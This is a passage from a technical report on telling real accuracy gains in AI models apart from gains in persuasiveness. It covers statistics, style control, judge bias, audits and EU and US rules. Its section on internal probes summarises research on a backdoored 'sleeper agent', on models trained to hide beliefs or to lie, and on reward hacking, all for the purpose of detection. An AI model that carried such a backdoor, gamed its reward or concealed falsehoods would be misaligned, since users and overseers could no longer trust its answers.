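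To support a claim that accuracy did not change, the evaluator has to choose an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest change that would be too small to matter. Accuracy counts as unchanged only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. (Testing each side of the margin at 5% leads to a 90% interval.)

*MisconceptDialogue* shows that whether two conditions count as equivalent can depend on the margin chosen. With 530 dialogues per condition, three pairs of conditions differed by 0.6, 1.5 and 2.1 points, none of them significantly. All three pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 10 points. With a margin of 5 points, only the pair that differed by 0.6 points did, and only narrowly, because its interval ran from −3.6 to +4.7.

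The right margin depends on the claim. In the tuning example from the start of this report, accuracy would need to have risen by 22 points to explain the higher approval, so a margin of 5 points is enough to show that better answers explain little of it. But a developer who wants to assure hospitals that a new tone does no harm needs a much smaller margin, because a loss of 2 points means 20 more wrong answers per 1,000.

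### What pairing saves

These numbers become much smaller if both versions answer the same questions and the evaluator compares them question by question. McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. In the invented example, there are 120 in the new version's favour and 80 in the old one's. The test statistic is

(120 − 80)² / (120 + 80) = 8

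If the versions were equally accurate, an imbalance this large would occur about 0.5% of the time. An evaluator who treated the same results as two separate samples would get a p-value of 0.16 and miss the improvement.

How much pairing saves depends on the flip rate, the share of questions that only one version gets right. Kübler and colleagues give about 10% as typical when developers compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Retraining a model to change its tone may change more answers than that, so the evaluator should measure the flip rate in a small pilot. The table uses 5% significance and 80% power, and the equivalence rows assume that true accuracy is unchanged at 70%.

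| What the evaluator wants to show | Separate questions, per version | Same questions, 10% flip rate | Same questions, 20% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rose from 70% to 72% | 8,080 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| Accuracy changed by less than 2 points | 8,990 | 2,140 | 4,280 |
| Accuracy changed by less than 5 points | 1,440 | 340 | 690 |

If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, the flip rate would be about 41% and pairing would save nothing.

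Pairing helps less when people judge the outputs, because different people have to judge the two versions' outputs, and people often disagree even about the same answer. If the verdicts on the two versions differed for 35% of the shared mistakes, an evaluator would need 42 shared mistakes instead of 62 to detect the rise from 40% to 65%.

Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip between right and wrong, since they lengthen the evaluation without helping to measure the difference in accuracy. They cut one large benchmark, MMLU Pro, almost in half this way while keeping most of the useful questions. This works for detecting a drop in accuracy but not for detecting an apparent gain, because comparing false acceptance requires the questions that both versions get wrong.

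### The rewrite test

The blinded test can show that people accept more wrong answers without showing why. The new version may write longer, friendlier and more confident answers, and it may also make different mistakes. In a rewrite test, the evaluator takes one set of answers, changes only the length, tone or certainty, and measures how much more or less often people accept them.

The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, which used nine versions of each answer, is a good template because it spread the questions evenly across the styles. Otherwise, one style might have got easier questions by chance. The evaluator should measure separately how much each style changes people's acceptance of right answers and of wrong ones, because a style that raises both equally persuades people without helping them judge.

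An evaluator can extend the test by rewriting each version's answers in the other version's style, to measure how much of a rise in approval comes from style and how much from content. The table shows this split for the earlier example in which accuracy rose from 70% to 74%.

| Approval rate | Old style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Old version's answers (70% right) | 75% | 86% |
| New version's answers (74% right) | 77% | 87% |

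Better answers account for only one or two points of the rise in approval, and the new style accounts for the rest. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should also have each version's original answers rewritten without changing their style. Otherwise, any polish that rewriting adds would look like an effect of the new style.

### Checking that the content stayed the same

If the evaluator only adds "I am sure that" to the front of an answer, the change hardly needs checking, because the rest of the text stays the same. But a language model that rewrites the answer may add or drop something, as happened with the unsure answers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

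To catch such changes, a checker can split both texts into separate claims and match them, looking for any fact, reason or qualification that appears in only one text. The checker shouldn't know which text is the original. The evaluator can also grade both texts against the answer key, though this catches only changes that affect the final answer.

The number of texts checked matters too. Ibrahim and colleagues checked 50 of the warm rewrites. Even if all 50 were faithful, as many as 6% of all the rewrites, or more than 200 replies, could have been unfaithful. An evaluator would have to check about 300 rewrites and find no changes in content to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% had any.

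Length is the hardest feature to isolate because a longer text has to contain something extra. An evaluator can pad the text with repetition, which is unrealistic, or let the model add background, which could be useful evidence. In that case, the evaluator should check, as Steyvers and colleagues did, whether the background helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Asking questions the way users do

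A careful test can still miss a loss of accuracy if its questions are worded like exam questions, as Ibrahim and colleagues found in their warmth study. They reworded medical exam questions to be more realistic, so that "A 15-year-old boy presents with" became "My brother, a 15-year-old".

The researchers asked questions in 18 ways. A question came alone or with one of eight kinds of personal remark, such as an expression of sadness or closeness, and in each case the user either did or didn't suggest a wrong answer. Every model got the same remark with the same question, so they could compare model versions question by question.

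Asking a model the same question with and without a user's wrong suggestion shows whether its errors come from agreeing with the user or from lacking the answer. If it is wrong both times, it probably didn't have the answer. If it is right when asked neutrally and wrong after the suggestion, the suggestion probably changed its answer.

Eighteen ways of asking and four sets of questions make 72 comparisons for each model. At a 5% significance level, three or four of them would look like real differences even if nothing had changed. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore used a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the differences they reported.

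An evaluator should report accuracy separately for each kind of message, because an average can hide a serious problem. Suppose accuracy falls by 4 points on ordinary messages and by 20 points on messages where the user is sad and mistaken. If one message in 50 is of the second kind, the average loss is 4.3 points, barely more than the loss on ordinary messages.

The people who judge the answers should also resemble users, who sometimes believe the wrong answer and may welcome agreement. For example, the evaluator can ask participants for their own answers first and pass them on to the system. The evaluator can then measure how often each version corrected the participants who started out wrong, and whether they accepted the correction.

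### Looking for errors inside the model

Because human judgement is slow and expensive, researchers have also looked inside models for signs of errors. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. Researchers score probes by AUROC, the discrimination score described earlier, given here as a percentage where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

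Wen and colleagues describe earlier research in which a probe scored 99.3% on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in its prompt. The earlier researchers built the probe by taking the difference between the model's activations when the answer to "Are you a helpful AI?" was yes and when it was no. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own model after RLHF. It did little better than guessing, even though they replaced the simple difference with a small neural network and reported the best result from many settings.

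The two models' flaws probably show up differently in their activations. The sleeper agent switches between two ways of writing programs, and the probe can detect the switch. RLHF doesn't train the model to switch this way, and if a model can't solve a problem, its activations may contain no sign that its answer is wrong. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites a study which found that when models recalled incorrect facts, their internal states were indistinguishable from those behind correct answers.

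### Newer probes

The most encouraging newer result comes from Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic problems that asked whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. They rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a proof, but rewarded "underivable" only if a program accepted the supporting work. At some reward levels, the model learned to answer "derivable" almost regardless of the truth. In ten such models, a probe fitted before this training still separated the two kinds of problem with an AUROC of 92 to 99%.

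However, the probe's scores had shifted, so with its original cutoff it classed 55 to 98% of the underivable problems as derivable, as the models did. An evaluator would therefore need problems with known answers to reset the cutoff before reusing the probe on a newly trained version.

Probes can also fail because of the examples used to train them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) used a game in which a model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true answer is always the one the task calls for, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't distinguish the two. Such probes scored below chance on deceptive conversations. Probes trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 100%, even on a model that reward training had taught to answer rivals falsely every time.

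On ordinary factual questions, probes are much weaker. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others. The probes scored 68 to 74% on one and 57 to 68% on the other. To stop the probes from relying on an answer's length or phrasing, the researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that label was right. Probes trained this way beat ordinary ones in five of six tests on new questions.

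If a probe has learned that longer answers are usually right, tuning that lengthens answers will raise the probe's estimate of accuracy along with users', even if no more of the answers are right. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that ten surface features of an answer's text predicted its correctness as well as probes did, or better. To help detect apparent gains, a probe should therefore at least outperform a classifier that uses only the text.

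A probe should also outperform the model's own output probabilities, which are easier to obtain. Villuri and colleagues tested a very small model that answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed, although half of the answers should have been "no". A probe separated the two halves with an AUROC of 96%, but the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" already reached 89%. Moving the cutoff between "yes" and "no" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

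Another risk of using a probe to compare two versions of a model is that the probe may detect only that one version has been trained further. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained one copy of each of five models on right answers and another on wrong ones. Probes distinguished the copies almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell to near chance on reworded questions. Fine-tuning also left a strong trace in the activations whatever the training data contained.

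Lie detectors show a similar gap between planted and trained behaviour. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested two probes and a detector based on output probabilities. Median accuracy was 81 to 85% on models told to lie and 50 to 65% on models trained to hide something, where chance is 50%. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning reached 82% on the trained models, but partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They also point out that a model trained to state a falsehood may have come to represent it as true, in which case there is no lie to detect.

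*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports more positive results. Its monitor reliably distinguished reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) from normal behaviour in several fine-tuned models, often early in a response. But none of these newer experiments used a model whose wrong answers had become more convincing to people, so nobody has yet shown that a probe can detect what Wen and colleagues' probe missed.

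### Reading the results

In the table below, "same" means that the evaluator has shown that the change is within the chosen margin. False acceptance is the rate on questions that both versions got wrong, unless the table gives a different rate.

| Accuracy | Approval | False acceptance | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Same or lower | A real gain |
| Same | Higher | Higher | An apparent gain |
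| Higher | Higher by more than the accuracy explains | Higher | A real gain with an apparent gain on top |
| Lower | Same or higher | Higher | A loss that approval conceals |
| Same | Higher | Same | Probably a useful rise in trust, because people accept more right answers |
| Higher | Same or lower | Same or lower | A real gain that people don't notice, perhaps because the new version sounds less sure |
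| Higher | Higher | Same on shared mistakes, higher over all mistakes | A real gain, but the remaining mistakes are harder to spot |
| No significant change, but the interval extends beyond the margin | Higher | Higher | People believe more wrong answers, but the test was too small to show whether accuracy changed |
| Same on plain questions, lower when users are upset or mistaken | Same or higher | Any | A loss that a standard test would miss |

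## What can be checked when the right answers are not known?

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key. An evaluator can still estimate how much of a model's popularity is associated with its style, and test whether a reward model or an AI judge gives higher scores for style alone. Neither check measures how often the model is right, which requires someone to work out the right answers for at least a random sample of questions.

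### Style control

When people vote between two answers, the better-looking one has an advantage. Style control tries to subtract it. LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced the method there in August 2024. Style control takes the Bradley–Terry formula, in which each model has a strength θ, and adds a term for the difference in style between the two answers:

P(i beats j) = σ(θi − θj + γ·(zi − zj))

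Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), z measures an answer's style, and γ is the effect of one unit of style on the vote. A regression estimates γ and all the strengths together from the votes.

Suppose model i wins 60% of its contests with model j, model i's answers have one unit more of style, and γ is 0.25. A win rate of 60% corresponds to ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 inside the brackets. Subtracting 0.25 leaves 0.155, so the estimated win rate if both models wrote in the same style is σ(0.155), or about 54%. If γ were 0.45, the adjusted win rate would be 49%, and model j would rank higher.

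LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) used four features: answer length and the number of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it divided the difference between two answers by their total, so 520 words against 500 counts as almost no difference, while 40 against 20 counts as a large one. It then rescaled the features to make their effects comparable. Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, equivalent to about 43 points on the leaderboard. The others were between 0.019 and 0.031.

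The table shows how some models' ranks changed.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell well below it. The change was similar on difficult requests, where GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to joint first.

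Gemini 1.5 Pro's rank rose, fell or stayed the same depending on which features LMSYS controlled for. Long answers usually have more formatting, so when the regression leaves out length, the formatting coefficients include part of its effect. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when length was left out and 0.031 when it was included. An adjusted rank therefore depends on the analyst's choices as well as on the votes.

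The leaderboard, now called Arena, still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control in 2026. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the ranking without style control the default for search in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently. In May 2026 it used the same technique to correct for two other biases it had found in a new kind of vote. The answer on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

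Outsiders can repeat the analysis with features they choose. LMArena has published its ranking code. It has also released 140,000 votes, with the length and formatting of each answer (LMArena, 2025).

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, adopted a similar correction a few months before Chatbot Arena did. Its AI judge, based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a developer could raise the score. The baseline model won 22.9% of contests against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

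The correction predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the request, then sets the difference in length to zero. With this correction, the same model scored 41.9% with concise answers and 51.6% with detailed ones. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, because a concise answer can leave out something useful.

The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). Arena did not yet control for style, and its voters liked long answers too. The closer match suggests the AI judge had favoured length even more than people did, but it doesn't show that the corrected ranking was closer to the truth.

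Dubois and colleagues also limited how large the length effect could become, to stop developers from exploiting the correction. Otherwise, a developer could have a model cut its answers short whenever it was doing badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length, and the corrected score would rise.

### What style control can't do

Style control adjusts only for features that someone has thought to measure. In 2025, Arena added emojis and emotional tone to the regression, and the rankings changed again. Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neither the original features nor the new ones include how certain an answer sounds, although Steyvers and colleagues showed that sounding certain affects what people believe. If a developer trained a model to sound more certain without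 writing more, the model could gain votes that style control would credit to its ability.

The correction can also remove credit for real quality. The regression estimates γ largely from contests between the same two models in which the difference in style varies. If a model writes longer answers to questions it can answer better, those answers win partly because of their quality, but the regression attributes the wins to length. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and better.

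Scale AI's leaderboard, described in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), controls for length, formatting and loading time. It includes loading time because users tended to prefer slower answers, and Scale AI suggests that they associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd place to 7th. But in Scale AI's data, Claude models with extended thinking beat the same models without it on difficult requests, so some of the extra time probably improved the answers.

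Style control can't show that any answer is correct. Suppose two models write answers of the same length and format, but one invents convincing quotations and voters prefer it. The difference in style is zero, so style control leaves the win rate unchanged. A large fall in rank under style control is a reason to suspect that a model's gain is only apparent, but a small fall doesn't show that the gain is real.

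### Pairs that differ only in style

With votes, an analyst has to correct for style afterwards. With a reward model or an AI judge, the evaluator can run a rewrite test instead, and cheaply, because a model can score thousands of answers. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines an unbiased judge as one whose average score *s* stays the same under any change of style *T* that keeps the content:

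E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, lists, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to exaggerate that feature, then rewrite the results back to normal. They compared the two rewrites so that any polish from rewriting would appear in both. Three people chose between the answers in each pair, and the majority decided.

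The researchers tested four reward models and three AI judges. They measured skew, which is how often a model scores the exaggerated version higher, and miscalibration, which is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. The models favoured lists in 89.5% of pairs and longer answers in 60.1%. Overall, their choices differed from the majority's 39.4% of the time. The reward models' choices differed more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. The AI judges picked the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

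Two judges who both chose at random would disagree half the time, so a miscalibration of 39.4% is not far from chance. Low miscalibration doesn't prove good judgement. The reward models had their lowest figure, about 13%, for lists, because people favoured lists about as often as the models did. A reward model that perfectly copied people's weakness for style would have zero miscalibration and still reward style. Skew is therefore the better measure when looking for apparent gains.

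The pairs differed in content as well as style. In one example, the short answer stated that exercise strengthens muscles and reduces stress, and the long one also mentioned 30 minutes a day and an effect on cortisol. A preference for the long answer could be due to the extra information.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra examples in which the worse answer had the exaggerated feature. This reduced average miscalibration to 32.5% but slightly increased it for lists and flattery. An evaluator should therefore repeat the whole set of tests after fixing one bias.

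In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, lists and bold text. Another set paired answers with padded versions almost three times as long. A score of +1 means the judge always picked the formatted or longer version, 0 means it had no preference, and −1 means it always picked the plain or shorter version.

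| AI judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

On 30 of the formatting pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97% of the time. The sample of people is small, but the difference is large. These judges are no longer the newest models, and they differed widely from one another, as the table shows, so a developer has to test the judge it uses.

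Soumik also included 25 pairs in which the shorter answer had been cut off and the longer one was better. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Without these pairs, a judge that always chose the shorter answer would seem immune to padding.

Real votes can supply test pairs without any rewriting. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected 1,000 Arena comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always favours the longer answer will fail on these pairs. But one that always favours the shorter answer would score 100%, so the set also needs a counterpart in which the longer answer is better.

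When researchers have the right answers, they can test whether a reward model prefers a plain correct answer to a polished wrong one. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models do little better than guessing on the hardest part of RM-Bench, a benchmark built this way. Developers could use the same test before training to find out whether a reward model will give high scores to polished mistakes.

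### Finding biases that nobody listed

Style pairs, like style control, require someone to think of the feature first. Some newer methods search for features without being told which ones to look for. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for shortcuts in RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers, and found length and formatting. In the part of the collection about factual accuracy, headers helped predict which answer was preferred. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs scored by one reward model, identified six features that the model might be rewarding wrongly, and used them to make training examples that reduced its biases.

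Some biases would be hard to guess. Fein and colleagues found that reward models can give higher scores to text that resembles the output of particular language models. On average, this resemblance explained about 1% of the variation in how answers were ranked, but for some language models it explained 4 to 16%.

A judge without any of these biases could still be poor at recognising the truth, because ignoring style is different from checking facts. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of model quality. Style pairs can show that a judge is unreliable, but they can't show that its approval measures accuracy.

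### Expert checks of a random sample

The most direct solution is to make a small answer key. The evaluator takes a random sample of the system's answers, and experts establish whether each one is right. The experts need enough time and access to sources, because judging whether an answer sounds right would again measure only how accurate it seems. They also shouldn't know which version of the system wrote each answer or how users reacted to it.

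Suppose experts check 400 answers and find 48 wrong, an error rate *p* of 12%. For a sample of *n* answers, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives 12% ± 3.2 points, or 8.8% to 15.2%. The size of the sample determines this margin, and it makes almost no difference whether the system has written a hundred thousand answers or a billion. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

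Even an interval this wide is enough to reject a claim that the system is 95% accurate, but detecting a small improvement would take thousands of checks, as it would with an answer key.

The interval accounts only for chance in which answers were sampled, not for errors that the experts missed, which are likely to be the most convincing ones. Having two experts check every answer separately gives some idea of how many they missed. Say the first finds 42 errors and the second finds 40, with 34 found by both, for a total of 48 different errors. The second expert caught 34 of the first one's 42, or 81%. If the second expert's 40 errors are also 81% of all the errors, there are about 49, so the two experts together missed only one or two.

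This estimate assumes that the two experts' oversights are unrelated. A well-made false claim may fool both of them, so the true number of errors is probably higher. If both experts missed the same 12 errors, the error rate would be 15%.

Experts will also be unable to settle some questions. Leaving these out could make the system look more accurate than it is, since it may do worst where the facts are hard to establish. Reporting a range is safer. If experts could not settle 20 of the other 352 answers, the error rate would be between 12% (all 20 right) and 17% (all 20 wrong), before allowing for sampling error.

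If the evaluator also asked users whether they believed each answer, the same sample gives the false acceptance rate. If users believed 36 of the 48 wrong answers, the rate is 75%, with an interval from about 63% to 87%. The evaluator can then check whether users who approve more of a new version also believe a larger share of its wrong answers, though with so few errors only a large change will be detectable.

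### Why complaints miss the errors that users accepted

Users' complaints give a company a ready list of suspected errors, and reviewing them is cheaper than checking answers at random. But people complain only when they think an answer is wrong, so complaints miss the errors that users believe. In an invented example, a system gives 10,000 answers, 1,200 of them wrong. Users believe 900 of the wrong answers and reject 300. They complain about a fifth of the ones they reject, so the company hears about only 60 of the 1,200 errors.

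| | Wrong answers that users believed | Wrong answers that users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 answers | 900 | 300 |
| Complaints | 0 | 60 |
| Random sample of 400 answers (expected) | 36 | 12 |

The complaints contain more errors than the random sample, but none of the kind that misleads people. Collecting more complaints wouldn't reveal those errors. Even if every user who rejected a wrong answer complained, the 300 complaints would include none of the other 900 errors.

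If the developer then fixed every error that users notice, complaints about errors would stop, but the error rate would fall only from 12% to 9%.

Arena had a related problem with the ranking of AI agents it launched in June 2026, which uses users' behaviour as well as their votes. One of its scores measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user had corrected it. Models that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score well, and they got no credit for being right the first time. In September, Arena changed the score to cover every reply that it could judge. The new score is fairer to careful models, but if a reply counts as right because the user didn't object, a mistake that the user believed still counts as a success.

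Complaints are still worth reading, because they can reveal rare and serious errors that a random sample would probably miss. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 400 answers has only about a 4% chance of including one.

The company in the example can also combine the two sources without bias. It reviews all 60 complaints and a random sample of 400 from the other 9,940 answers. If 46 of those 400 (11.5%) are wrong, the estimate is about 1,143 errors among the answers that drew no complaint. Adding the 60 gives 1,203, close to the true 1,200.

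## What should an audit ask for, and what do the rules require?

An auditor should test the version of a system that people use, and measure how often its answers are right and how often people accept the wrong ones. EU law will require some companies to state how accurate their AI systems are, but not before December 2027. In the United States, regulators have acted against companies over accuracy figures they considered false or unsupported. Neither approach clearly covers a change that makes wrong answers more convincing while every published figure stays true.

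### How apparent gains mislead an auditor

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system that answers doctors' questions. The supplier reports that doctors in a trial accepted 86% of the answers as correct. Even if the hospital knew that the doctors had accepted 95% of the right answers, it couldn't work out the system's accuracy without also knowing how many wrong answers they had accepted.

| Share of wrong answers that doctors accepted | Accuracy, if they accepted 86% of all answers |
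|---|---|
| 40% | 84% |
| 65% | 70% |
| 80% | 40% |

The supplier may offer the 86% figure in good faith, and it suggests that doctors would use the system. But either a good system or one that is wrong more often than right could get that figure.

A supplier may also have real accuracy figures that come from another version of the product, much as Meta advertised a leaderboard score from a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it hadn't released. Naveed and Fain found that new standing instructions alone can change a model's accuracy, so an auditor has to test the whole product, including its instructions, search tools and interface.

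General benchmarks can miss the failures that matter to users, as they did with most of the warmer models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained. If a supplier submits only benchmark scores, an auditor should also ask for results from conversations, including ones in which the user is upset or mistaken.

Even a good audit goes out of date when the developer updates the system. Suppose a developer compares each update with the previous version and counts accuracy as unchanged if it falls by less than 2 points. Five updates that each lower accuracy by 1.5 points could all pass, leaving the system 7.5 points less accurate than the one the auditor tested. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so this could happen quickly. Also comparing each update with the audited version would reveal the decline.

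### What to request

The table lists what an auditor should request and how much of it someone could check using only the product.

| Request | What it helps to show | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifiers and dates for the model, standing instructions, search tools and interface | Whether the tested system is the one in use | Partly, if the product displays them |
| Counts of right and wrong answers before and after each update, on the same questions | Whether accuracy changed | Yes for the current version, but for older ones only with saved answers |
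| Shares of right and wrong answers that people accept, before and after each update | Whether people believe more mistakes | Yes, by paying people to judge answers, with the same limit on older versions |
| Signals that the developer rewarded in post-training | Whether training favoured correctness or approval | No |
| Interface changes, the reasons for them and the results of any trials | Whether a change informs users or only persuades them | The change, but not the reasons |
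| A random sample of real answers, with private details removed | How often the system is wrong in everyday use | No |

Error counts are more useful than percentages, because an auditor can use them to test whether a change was due to chance. They should include how many questions each version got right that the other got wrong. The auditor should keep some of the questions secret, because a developer who has seen them can train the model on them.

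The acceptance results should include separate figures for the mistakes that both versions made. They should also describe who judged the answers, how long the judges had, and what they could look up. A low false acceptance rate among experts with an hour and a search engine is weak evidence that users who spend a minute on an answer will catch its mistakes.

For post-training, the auditor needs to know what the raters saw and what the developer asked them to judge. If the developer used a reward model, the auditor should ask how often it scored a wrong answer above a right one. The auditor should also ask how many versions the developer tried and how it chose among them, since the best of many scores is partly due to luck.

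An auditor can learn from a developer's reasons for changing an interface. A developer who added confidence labels to help users find mistakes should have separate results for right and wrong answers. If the developer has only satisfaction scores, it doesn't know whether the labels help.

### What an outsider can find out

Someone with an ordinary account can write questions with known answers, ask the product those questions every month and save the replies. When the product changes, they can compare the new replies with the old ones and pay people to judge both. They have to start before the update, because a company may withdraw the old version as soon as it releases the new one.

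This method has several limits. A company may give different users different versions at the same time, as xAI did in its unannounced trial of Grok 4.1. A model may also detect test questions and answer them more carefully than ordinary ones. And an outsider's questions aren't a random sample of what people ask, so the measured error rate may not match the rate in everyday use.

### What the EU AI Act requires

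The EU's AI Act places its main accuracy duties on the providers of "high-risk" AI systems, meaning the companies that supply them. High-risk systems include those for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and those in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside both groups.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* reproduces the main provision on accuracy. High-risk systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. In the instructions for use, providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics they used. The article doesn't set a minimum level or a metric. It leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

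These instructions are for deployers, the organisations that use a system, not for the public. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must state the accuracy a deployer can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. For example, a provider that knew its system made more mistakes when users were upset would apparently have to disclose this. The instructions must also describe any changes to the system and its performance that the provider had planned when it first assessed whether the system met the Act's requirements.

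The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. Providers must also enable these overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which here means relying on a system automatically or too much. But the article doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers accept wrong outputs. A provider might try to comply by displaying a warning, although the German experiment with a standing disclaimer suggests that many people would ignore it.

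None of these three articles applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 13 to 15, for high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 13 to 15, for high-risk systems in products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

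Other systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Commission can also limit these duties for products under Annex I where other EU laws protect people equally well.

The law firm Steptoe notes that the delay doesn't suspend duties already in force, such as those for general-purpose models, or the transparency duties that generally apply from August 2026. But neither group includes the Article 15 duty to declare accuracy.

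### A change that leaves every figure true

A hypothetical system recommends job applicants to recruiters. Its instructions correctly list its accuracy as 85%. In 2028, the provider makes its explanations longer and more confident. Accuracy stays at 85%, but recruiters now accept 65% of its wrong recommendations instead of 40%.

The provider seems to comply with Article 15, because the declared figure is still true and accuracy has been consistent. Article 13 is less clear. It requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret outputs and use them appropriately, and a regulator could argue that unjustified confidence prevents this. *Recital 74* (as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) urges providers to keep descriptions of performance "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements". But a recital explains a law and doesn't create a duty by itself, and this one concerns information about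 performance, not the tone of the system's answers.

The strongest case against the provider is probably under Article 14. Recruiters used to catch 60% of the wrong recommendations and now catch 35%, so their oversight has become less effective. But a regulator would need acceptance rates from before and after the change to show this, and the article doesn't require the provider to collect them.

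If the system had been on the market before December 2027, the regulator would first have to show that the new explanations were a significant change in its design. The Act's ban on some manipulative and deceptive techniques already applies. But it covers only techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so it probably wouldn't cover an ordinary change of tone.

### Workado's 98% claim

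US consumer protection law, by contrast, generally doesn't require a company to publish an accuracy figure, but it does require evidence for any figure the company publishes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this law nationally, applied it to Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text.

The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, compares the advertised accuracy with test results that the model's developers had published.

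| | Figure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy that Workado advertised | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on non-academic text, some by people and some by AI | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written non-academic text that the model detected | 53.2% |

Students in Norway had trained Workado's model for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT. Workado hadn't tested the model on the kinds of text its customers submitted. According to the FTC, Workado took its 98.3% figure from the results on academic text and used it to advertise a tool for marketing copy and other everyday writing. It also promoted the tool for text by Claude, Bard and GPT-4, which the students had not used in training.

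The two lower figures measure different things. If they came from the same test, and people wrote half of its texts, the model would have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly. The complaint gives 53% as the accuracy on AI-written text only, but an FTC press release gave it as the accuracy on general-purpose content. This confusion is a good reason to require the metric along with the number, as the EU's Article 15 does.

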